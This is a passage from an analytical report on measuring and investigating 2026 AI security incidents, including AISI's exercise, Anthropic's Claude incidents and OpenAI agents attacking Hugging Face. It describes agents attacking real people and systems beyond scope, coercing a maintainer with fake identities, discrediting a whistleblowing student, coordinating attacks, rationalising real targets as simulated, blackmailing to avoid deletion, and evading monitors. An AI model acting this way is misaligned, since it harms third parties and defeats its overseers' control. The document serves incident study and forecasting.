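The coverage continued to give AI a larger role than the postmortem did. On the same day, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking "so much easier now", and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presented the remark as blaming AI for the breach. The headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) blames employees for programming with AI. According to the article itself, an AI coding tool was the bait, and an employee who tried to install it got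 malicious software instead. Binance replaced the employee's computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the team and later got in through a different engineer.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gives a more careful account in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argues that the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's own AI. On 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Segal says of the other steps that "none of it required a model". That makes the theft poor evidence that the attackers used AI to write messages or code, though they may have done so.

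On the four-level scale, most of the steps look like level 1. Even if the whole campaign deserves level 4, the credit belongs to the people who planned it over several months. The theft should raise forecasts of attacks through the AI tools that companies connect to their own systems, because many other companies offer attackers the same opportunity. What it shows about AI's hacking ability depends on what the hijacked tool did. If the tool only passed on the attackers' commands, ordinary remote-control software could have replaced it. If it worked out for itself how to reach the other two computers, the incident would be evidence of capability, but Binance would need to publish the tool's instructions and actions before anyone could judge how much capability it showed.

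## Counting attempts, failures and undetected cases

Binance reported that it had stopped 57 attempts in 2026, so about one in 58 of the attacks it noticed got through. Reports on AI agents seldom give even this much information. The best exception is AISI's account of its July 2026 cyber exercise, which counts the runs where nothing went wrong as well as those that made the news.

### The AISI exercise

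AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. On 28 July it discovered that an agent had been acting against real people on the internet. Staff then reviewed all the runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

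| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | 95% interval | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5 to 15% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 7% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5 to 14% | 19 |

The 8% rate across all runs is nearly useless for forecasting because it depends on how often AISI happened to use each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, about 26 would have gone wrong at its observed rate.

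Mythos 5's 21% came from runs with open internet access and disabled cyber filters. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. The two networks differed in difficulty. *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026) reports that agents started inside one network but had to break into the other, and that the prompt error that made some runs look unsolvable affected the harder one.

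A forecaster would therefore want the nine affected runs split by prompt. Suppose that 25 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs had the faulty prompt and that 8 of the 9 affected runs were among them. The rate would be 32% with the faulty prompt and 6% with the correct one, and the overall rate of 21% would describe neither group. The actual rate with the correct prompt can't be zero, since AISI says some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed.

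### What 43 runs can establish

A 95% interval is, roughly, the range of underlying rates that fit the observed count. Nine affected runs in 43 would be unsurprising if the model's true rate were 15% or 30%, but very surprising if it were 3% or 60%. If evaluators repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Most of the intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula, which copes well with small counts:

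(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Mythos 5 the formula gives 23.3% plus or minus 11.9 points, or 11 to 35%.

When the count is zero, a simpler way to estimate an upper limit on the true rate is to divide 3 by the number of runs. For the five other models, 3/44 is about 7%. At that rate, all 44 runs would still be free of incidents about 4% of the time. But each model had only about nine runs, if AISI divided them evenly, and a model with a true rate of 28% would get through nine runs without an incident about once in 20 tries. The lack of incidents therefore doesn't establish that any one of the five behaves better than Mythos 5.

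The evidence that Mythos 5 behaves worse than GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger. If the two had the same underlying rate, their ten affected runs would split this unevenly only about 2% of the time.

### Runs that influenced each other

These calculations assume the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, along with accounts and instructions for reusing them. Later agents found and used these. AISI says its 19 cases "clustered into a few connected behaviours" and came mainly from a single agent's sustained effort.

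If three of the nine affected Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because the agent came across something an earlier run had left behind, then 6 of 43 runs would have gone wrong anyway (14%, with an interval of 7 to 27%). The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would then be weaker, because two models equally prone to going wrong would produce a split this uneven about 12% of the time. AISI's later simulations did find a wide gap between the two models, so the difference is probably real, but the July runs alone are weak evidence for it.

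Statisticians often handle dependence by asking how many independent runs would carry the same information. If runs come in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the runs in a group are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 simulated scenarios and ran Mythos 5 five times on each. Mythos 5 attempted the forbidden attack in 60% of the 500 runs. If the runs were all independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. If ρ is 0.5, the formula gives the equivalent of only 167 independent runs, and the margin is 7 points. If all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would in effect be 100 runs and a margin of 10 points.

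The July runs don't divide cleanly into groups, so nobody can simply look up their ρ. But if the 43 Mythos 5 runs carried as much information as 20 independent runs, the interval would widen from 11–35% to 9–43%. AISI has published HiBayES, a tool for modelling evaluation data with this kind of structure. To use such a tool, an outsider would need to know the order of the runs and which ones picked up material from others.

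The attack on Hugging Face is a more extreme example. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a shared message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Treating the agents as independent gives a participation rate of 58% with an interval of 56 to 61%. That interval is too narrow, because most of the 700 might not have joined an attack on their own. For a forecast about groups of agents, the whole episode is closer to one observation than to 1,200.

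### Runs, actions and incidents

A retrospective can record AISI's exercise as 10 runs, 19 actions or one incident. Runs are usually the best unit for forecasting what the next agent will do. Actions are a better measure of how much trouble an agent causes once it has overstepped, but their count is less stable. According to a blog post by the company Hyrax, 7 of the 19 actions occurred in the worst single run. Without that run, Mythos 5's actions per run would drop from 0.40 to 0.24, while its share of affected runs would fall only from 21% to 19%. The number of actions also depends on whether the investigators count five messages to the same person as one action or five.

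Runs are also an imperfect unit for counting because their lengths can differ greatly. In the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical report, the worst run lasted 34.5 hours. An agent that works for a day and a half has many more chances to overstep than one that finishes in ten minutes, yet each counts as one run.

Run length matters when evaluators search old records for incidents. Pignati reports that the 122 July runs contained more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 each, and that AISI was rescanning roughly 40,000 past runs with four million messages, or about 100 each. If risk grows in proportion to the number of messages, those 40,000 runs carried about as much risk as 2,300 runs of July's length. Finding no incidents in them would therefore be much less reassuring than finding none in 40,000 runs of July's length.

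Public databases mostly count incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers all 19 actions and both models in one entry. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, gives each attacking operation one entry, so an operation against 30 companies counts the same as an attack on one. The tracker had 289 entries by 17 November 2026.

Reports of the same incident can also give different dates. AISI says the behaviour began on 25 July, and the AI Incident Database uses 26 July. OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) is dated 20 August and wrongly describes the agent as the work of a British government laboratory. A forecaster who merged the two databases by month could easily count the incident twice, once in July and once in August. Giving every report the incident's official identifier, where one exists, would prevent this (AISI's is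 INC-2026-07-28-01).

### Which runs belong in the denominator

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

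Six in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000, while AISI's ten in 122 is about 8 in 100. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, but most of the difference may be unrelated to the models.

AISI had opened the internet to its agents on purpose. Anthropic searched runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", and it doesn't give the number in which a route was actually open. All six affected runs involved test environments from one outside partner, where a misunderstanding had left the connection on. The rate among exposed runs, those in which the event could have happened, depends entirely on that missing number:

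| Runs with an open route | Affected runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 (all those searched) | 6 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 73 | 6 | 8%, the same as AISI's |

Nothing published suggests that the true number was as low as 73. But without the true number, a forecaster can't tell whether Claude rarely misuses an open connection or rarely had one. This matters to a company that plans to give every agent internet access, because only the misuse rate among exposed runs applies to its agents.

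The numerators also differ. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude got into someone's systems, while AISI counted unsanctioned actions whether or not they worked, and the most serious of those failed. If AISI had counted only successful intrusions, it might have had few affected runs or none. Anthropic might have had more than six if it had included failed attempts, since some agents may have attacked real systems without getting in.

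Failed attacks need their own count, as do attacks that an agent considered and dropped. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 10 of 100 exposed runs and succeeds in one. A report of "one incident in 100 runs" omits nine failed attacks that a more capable successor might complete. In a run without an attack, the agent may never have thought of attacking, may have decided that it would be wrong, or may have looked for a way in and found none. When Mythos 5 held back in AISI's simulations, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, so at least some of its runs without an attack are better evidence of limited ability than of restraint.

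The right denominator also depends on whose risk the forecast is about. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, a single run scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company. The rate of harm was one in one per run, which is the rate relevant to someone running the agent, but only about 0.01% per target.

A fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reached outside systems in January, was not discovered until August. Anthropic's second search was far larger than its first, and by September it had covered about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for closer review.

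If the January case was a single run, the total is now seven affected runs in 481 million, or about 1.5 in 100 million. That is almost 3,000 times lower than the rate from the first search, even though Anthropic had found an additional case. A collection that large must include a great many runs with no target and no way to reach one. The wider search gives better grounds for believing that Anthropic has found most of its cases, but it is a poor basis for a rate. A report can give both the number of transcripts searched and the number of exposed runs among them, as long as it keeps the two separate.

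### Missed cases

AISI's first warning came from general network monitoring, which detected unusual data leaving a test machine. The alarm led staff to one run, and they then reviewed the others and found nine more affected runs. If they had relied on the alarm alone, they would have reported 1 affected run in 122 (under 1%) instead of 10 (8%).

Someone outside the institute probably noticed the behaviour first. SC Media reports that a student warned the open-source project's maintainer about the malicious code while the agent was still active, and that the agent responded by trying to discredit the student. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alert, so the student's warning almost certainly came before the alert.

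A report should identify who first noticed the incident, at least by role, because the victims may not have noticed it. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion. The Washington Post, in a story excerpted by the AI Incident Database, reported that OpenAI staff took weeks to notice what their models had begun doing that spring. A forecaster who relied on victims' reports would have counted almost none of these events.

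Late detection also distorts trends. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest April case and seven months to find its January case. If delays like these are typical, any count of the most recent quarter's incidents will be too low, and a real increase may look like a levelling off.

The January case might suggest that Anthropic's first search found three of four incidents, or 75%, but with only four cases, the interval runs from 30 to 95%. It's also unclear whether the first search included the January run and missed the incident, or never included the run. More careful reading could help only if the run was included; otherwise, the search would have to be wider. Reports should therefore give the period, models and test environments that a search covered. Coverage can also change during an investigation, as when Wijk and colleagues noted in a draft that their set of transcripts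 was incomplete and OpenAI invited them back to work with a fuller one.

No one can read 481 million transcripts, so large searches depend on AI systems to do most of the reading. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has described using AI reviewers to search for cheating in its tests. It gave them a list of known types of cheating, examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for anything unfamiliar. That category is valuable because incidents often involve behaviour that nobody had listed. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a process in which evaluators repeatedly test and revise AI reviewers of this kind before relying on them.

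Testing a scanner on a random sample of transcripts that it didn't flag works poorly for rare events. Suppose staff read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first stage passed over, and found nothing wrong. By the rule for zero counts, up to 0.1% of the rest, or about 470,000 transcripts, could still be missed cases. A better test is to plant known cases and count how many the scanner catches. In a two-stage search, the catch rates multiply. If the first stage catches 90% of planted cases and the second confirms 80% of those, the search finds 72% overall, and four discoveries suggest between five and six cases in all.

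Even this estimate may be too optimistic, because planted cases resemble those the searchers already had in mind. Some real cases are also harder to spot than others. Järviniemi and colleagues relay Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged one of the Mythos 5 cases, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look justified. A scanner that reads the same reasoning may miss the same cases, so using it to check the monitor might not reveal them.

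### When the counting stopped

An evaluator that stops testing because something went wrong will tend to overestimate the failure rate. For example, if a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, and the evaluator always stops at the first bad run and divides one by the number of runs so far, the estimate will average about 16%. This happens because an early failure produces a very high estimate and ends the test before later runs can correct it.

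When testing stops at the kth bad run, after n runs in total, the corrected estimate of the rate is (k − 1)/(n − 1), which leaves out the run that ended the test. AISI stopped because of an alarm, so the formula doesn't quite fit its case, but it gives a rough idea of the size of the bias. It would lower AISI's overall rate from 8.2% to 7.4%. This bias is small with ten affected runs, and any runs that AISI cut short would bias the rate in the other direction because they had less time to go wrong.

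It is better to fix the number of runs in advance, or to use a rule that doesn't depend on whether the results look bad. AISI's optstop tool continues testing where estimates are uncertain and stops once they are precise or stable enough. A search through old transcripts also needs a stated endpoint, because finishing the planned set supports a stronger claim than stopping when staff run out of time.

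### The counts to report

The freight company's notice about its invoice agent could have included all of this in a few lines. The whole example is invented, including the search results and dates below.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attempts | The agent tried the payroll password in 3 runs |
| Failures | 2 of the 3 attempts failed; in 5 other runs the agent considered using the password and didn't |
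| Exposed runs | 300 of 3,000, according to the folder's access records |
| Search coverage | Automated scan of all 3,000 runs, which caught 18 of 20 planted cases; a payroll clerk had noticed the first real one |
| Stopping rule | All runs from 1 June to 31 July, a period chosen before anyone started counting |

The observed rate of attempts is 3 in 300, or 1%, with an interval of 0.3 to 2.9% if the runs were independent. The scan caught 90% of the planted cases, so the true number of attempts was probably three or four. If the company leaves the password within reach in another 1,000 runs, a forecaster should expect about 11 attempts, although anything from a few to about 30 is consistent with the evidence.

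## Re-running the incident to test its explanation

Counts like the freight company's show how often an agent tried to use a password, but not why. Anyone forecasting what the same model will do at another company needs to know the reason. Anthropic explained four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests in 2026, then changed its explanation within six weeks, largely because it re-ran parts of the incidents under altered conditions.

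### The four Claude incidents

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026. It disclosed the fourth, which dated from January, on 9 September, after further searches of old transcripts. In each case, a Claude model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise that the security firm Irregular had built. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. None of the prompts named the systems in scope, and the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's released models were off. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

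| Model | Runs | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Got into an outsider's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | Ran out of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took data from a real company that it mistook for the fictional target | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
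| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Timed out while preparing a second package |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems | Stopped after recognising a real company |

Only the research model stopped because its target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, the correct year.

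The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop for a different reason. It had accidentally cut off its own target, so it could no longer solve the task, but the command for giving up didn't work because of a second configuration error. According to Anthropic, it tried to give up seven more times.

### The July explanation

In July, six days after finding the first three incidents, Anthropic judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. Anthropic argued that the models had been misinformed about the internet and had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as simulated ones. It also noted that only the newest of the three models stopped. This was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though Anthropic wanted more tests before concluding that they did.

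The evidence for this explanation was mostly what the models had written about their beliefs. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had added two faults in the models to the explanation. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic still partly blamed the set-up and had not yet settled whether the models knew they were on the real internet.

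In September, Anthropic concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned, and that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. It had examined the first three incidents in depth, but not yet the one from January.

### How replay works

Replay means running a model again from the conditions of an incident, often many times. It has four steps:

1. Restore the state. Investigators cut the transcript at a chosen moment, usually just before the harm, and give the model everything up to that point.
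2. Sample many continuations. A model's output is partly random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. If a continuation runs for several steps, a second model can imitate the responses of websites and other tools, so that nothing touches a real system.
3. Change one condition, such as an instruction, a tool, the model version or the evidence that the target is real.
4. Compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without the change.

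Anthropic's replay of the Opus 4.7 incident is a clear example:

| What Anthropic added | Any action against the real company | Changing data, scanning or trying to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

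Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, so further evidence of this made little difference, as one would expect. Evidence that the model lacked permission to attack had a large effect. It had apparently assumed that it was allowed to attack anything it could reach, and it questioned this assumption in only 1.5% of replays.

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 48 replays per condition. At that sample size, the margin of error on the difference between two rates near 70% is about 19 percentage points. The notice's effect is far larger than that, but the registration record could have lowered the rate by 10 points without the test detecting it.

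### What replay showed about Mythos 5 and the research model

If Mythos 5 had published the package because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it less likely to go ahead. Anthropic tested this by replaying the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan. After Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays both before and after the change.

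Telling Mythos 5 plainly that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, but it still looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

Mythos 5 could also recognise the evidence it had dismissed. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, whereas the model hadn't addressed the question in its reasoning for 27% of its actions. But for the other 72%, it had described the outputs as part of a simulation.

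Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they replayed the worst run of AISI's own July exercise. They restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the software maintainer it was targeting was a real person. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually say when asked that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, and in 3 of 25 runs after the researchers added a section telling it not to attack.

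The position of an instruction may explain part of the difference between these results and Anthropic's. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it of the permitted scope immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A single instruction at the start of a long task is therefore likely to give less protection than a short test would suggest.

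The research model's decision to stop, which in July was the only evidence that newer models behave better, was mostly luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten further actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about half of such runs would still be going after 120 actions (0.945¹² ≈ 0.51). If the decisions were strongly correlated, some runs might never stop.

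Other replays of the research model support part of the July explanation. In these, Anthropic told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target. Not having that option evidently contributed to the incident.

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity with tools that translate it into words. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) one tool's description indicated a real system. The model could have had doubts it didn't write down, but the tool's descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The replays are a much better reason to doubt that a sincere, well-founded belief explains what Mythos 5 did.

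The September explanation is more convincing for Mythos 5, though a sealed network would still have prevented all four incidents. The choice matters to a forecaster because the July explanation implies that fixing the network solves most of the problem, while the September one implies that similar behaviour is likely wherever Mythos 5 has a hard task and an open connection. AISI's exercise, in which the internet access was deliberate, supports the September forecast.

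### The 82% figure

Replays that begin in the middle of a transcript include the bad decisions the model has already made, so Anthropic also built simulated exercises that started from scratch. In one set, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Anthropic counted an action as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

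The 95% interval for the 82% figure is 75 to 87%, but it covers only sampling error. The figure doesn't measure how likely the original incident is to happen again, because none of these runs started from it. The tasks were impossible to solve within the rules, and the AI system conducting the test tried to draw out bad behaviour. In 76% of the harmful runs, Mythos 5 also said the whole environment was fake, which was true this time, and in the other 24% it said the people in the environment were fake.

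The figure is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment in other coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models clearly improve on Mythos 5, as the company reports. But they do no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on the capture-the-flag exercise, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than a point on a steady trend. The coding tasks give better grounds for expecting further improvement. Anthropic is wary of ranking the models precisely, because the results depend on details of the automated tester.

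Anthropic also tested one possible cause by taking a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and giving it more exercises that teach appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. The resulting model had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the final model's training, partly over concerns that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. Forecasts for the next model should therefore depend partly on whether its developer also leaves them out.

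### From one event to a rate

Investigators choose how many continuations to run in a replay, so they can estimate how often a behavior occurs rather than only show that it can occur. If they record attempts and successes separately, they can also distinguish the model's propensity to try something from its capability to succeed.

Suppose that the freight company restores its invoice agent to the moment just after it opened the file containing the payroll password, and runs 200 continuations under each of three conditions:

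| Condition | Attempts to use the password | Successful changes to payroll | Attempts per run | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 40 | 14 | 20% | 35% |
| Told to use only its assigned logins | 4 | 1 | 2% | Too few to judge |
| Newer model | 10 | 9 | 5% | 90% |

The newer model does less damage overall, with 9 successful changes instead of 14, but a far larger share of its attempts succeed. A forecaster should expect the newer model to cause fewer accidents of this kind, and criminals who tell it to break in to succeed more often.

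Investigators can also isolate propensity by making the task easy. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic deliberately used simple weaknesses, so a model that didn't attack was probably unwilling rather than unable. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated company. Anthropic had also trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that rewarded cheating, and that version attacked the company in 38% of runs.

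### Where replay can mislead

Investigators choose the starting point for replays because something went wrong there. The freight agent tried the password in 20% of these invented replays, but in only 1% of the exposed runs that the company counted. Both figures can be right if one exposed run in 20 reaches the moment when the agent opens the file, since 1/20 × 20% = 1%. A report that gives a replay rate should therefore include how often ordinary runs reach the same point.

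The choice of starting point can also make newer models look better than they are. From the point Anthropic chose in the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays and Mythos 5.1 in about 85%. Mythos 5 was the worst of nine models on its own transcript, and Opus 4.7 was the worst on its own. This is partly expected, since investigators picked those moments because those models had failed there. A newer model also has to continue from actions it didn't take. Opus 5 held back every time on the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never on the research model's.

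A model may also recognise that it is being tested. This can bias a rate in either direction, since a model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more freely, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay analysis because it was so often aware of the simulation. In their separate set of 100 scenarios, the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

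Improvements in the same scenarios can be hard to interpret. Mythos 5.1 attempted the forbidden attack in 0.3% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. But the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

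Sometimes investigators can't restore the original environment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends keeping at least the full message history and copies of the files the agent worked on. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live websites that have since changed. A model that imitates those websites may show the agent different information than it originally saw, or make it obvious that the websites are simulated.

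If the developer has withdrawn the model, investigators may have to use its successor. The successor might help them test how easy the task was, but its behaviour is weak evidence of the original model's propensity. For example, replaying the Mythos 5 incident with only Mythos 5.1 would have made the behaviour look much rarer than it was.

### The case for model forensics

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model did something alarming, in particular whether it knowingly violated the user's intent (misalignment) or caused harm without realising it (a mistake).

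The post lists ten alarming behaviours for which follow-up work found a more benign explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They had received conflicting instructions, and the behaviour disappeared when researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of tests where it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

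A good investigation tests the predictions of competing explanations. The post describes a coding task in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to fix many old errors before it could save its work. In 13% of runs, it bypassed them. If it was avoiding effort, it should have done this less when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it was knowingly deceiving its user, it should have tried to steer reviewers away from the shortcut, but the investigators found no sign of this. They concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warned, however, that their test could have missed a cover-up.

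The ten cases don't show how often alarming behaviour is harmless, because they were selected to support the post's argument. Some of the explanations also aren't very reassuring. An 18% rate of blackmail is still high. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview acted too aggressively because it was overly eager to finish its task. Anthropic counts reckless behaviour by the same model as an earlier, milder form of the misalignment in its 2026 incidents.

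The main objection to looking for harmless explanations is that the model's own account may be part of what went wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the software maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found in models' answers favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says that nothing around it is real.

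This is a good reason to do more forensics rather than accept the first harmless explanation. Anthropic's July explanation was the harmless one, and replaying the incident undermined it. A harder problem is that investigators still depend on a model's written reasoning for ideas about what to test, and future models' written reasoning may reveal less.

Some people also object that developers won't withdraw a profitable model whatever an investigation finds. But according to the post, developers have many cheaper options, such as closer monitoring, and knowing the cause helps them choose among these.

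## Preserving the record and having outsiders check it

Investigators need surviving transcripts to replay an incident, and readers can't rely on the findings unless someone besides the developer has seen the evidence. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best case to learn from because the victim, the developer and an outside team all published accounts of it. Over six weeks, the apparent number of attackers rose from one to about 700.

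### From one attacker to 700

The first account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July. An "autonomous AI agent system" had broken into part of the company's production systems, and the attack log held more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the attack or which model they had used, but thought the model might be a jailbroken commercial one or an open-weight one without safeguards.

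This pointed to a criminal operator, so a forecaster would have predicted more deliberate misuse. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. The description was accurate, but nobody had told the AI to attack Hugging Face.

The same day, OpenAI staff who were investigating a break-in on their own systems asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials they had found, but Hugging Face had already cancelled them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

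On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had carried out the attack while being tested on the ExploitGym benchmark with reduced cyber refusals. This made the incident evidence about propensity as well as capability. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" but did not say how many agents had taken part. Readers could infer from "pre-release" that customers would soon get the stronger model, until OpenAI added to the same page a week later that it had never intended to release that model.

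OpenAI also wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which made its monitoring look better than it was. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report of 26 August that, after a monitoring alert on 27 June, staff had already found agents misusing an internal server during an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that the run didn't have to stop. After an outage on 4 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July. Hugging Face shut the attackers out on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to them.

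noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates Hugging Face's full reconstruction to 27 July. As quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, it covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, all by "the agent". Two days later, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) wrote of "two autonomous OpenAI agents", apparently mistaking two models for two agents.

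The pace of the attack could not have revealed this mistake, because 17,600 actions in that time is fewer than three a minute, which one agent could manage. Hugging Face had also recovered the actions from a single outside machine that the agents used as a base, so the work of hundreds of agents probably looked like the work of one. A forecaster who believed in a single attacker would have overestimated what one agent can do and underestimated the cost of repeating the attack. If each agent cost $400, an invented figure, the forecaster would put the cost at $400 when 700 agents would cost $280,000.

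METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) made the number of agents public on 26 August. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found the shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

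These figures could lead to the opposite mistake, because nobody knows how many agents the attack needed. A single agent found the exposed credentials and, a day later, the first way to extract internal data. METR also finds it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Replaying the attack with smaller groups could show whether 20 agents would have been enough.

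### Two reports on the same day

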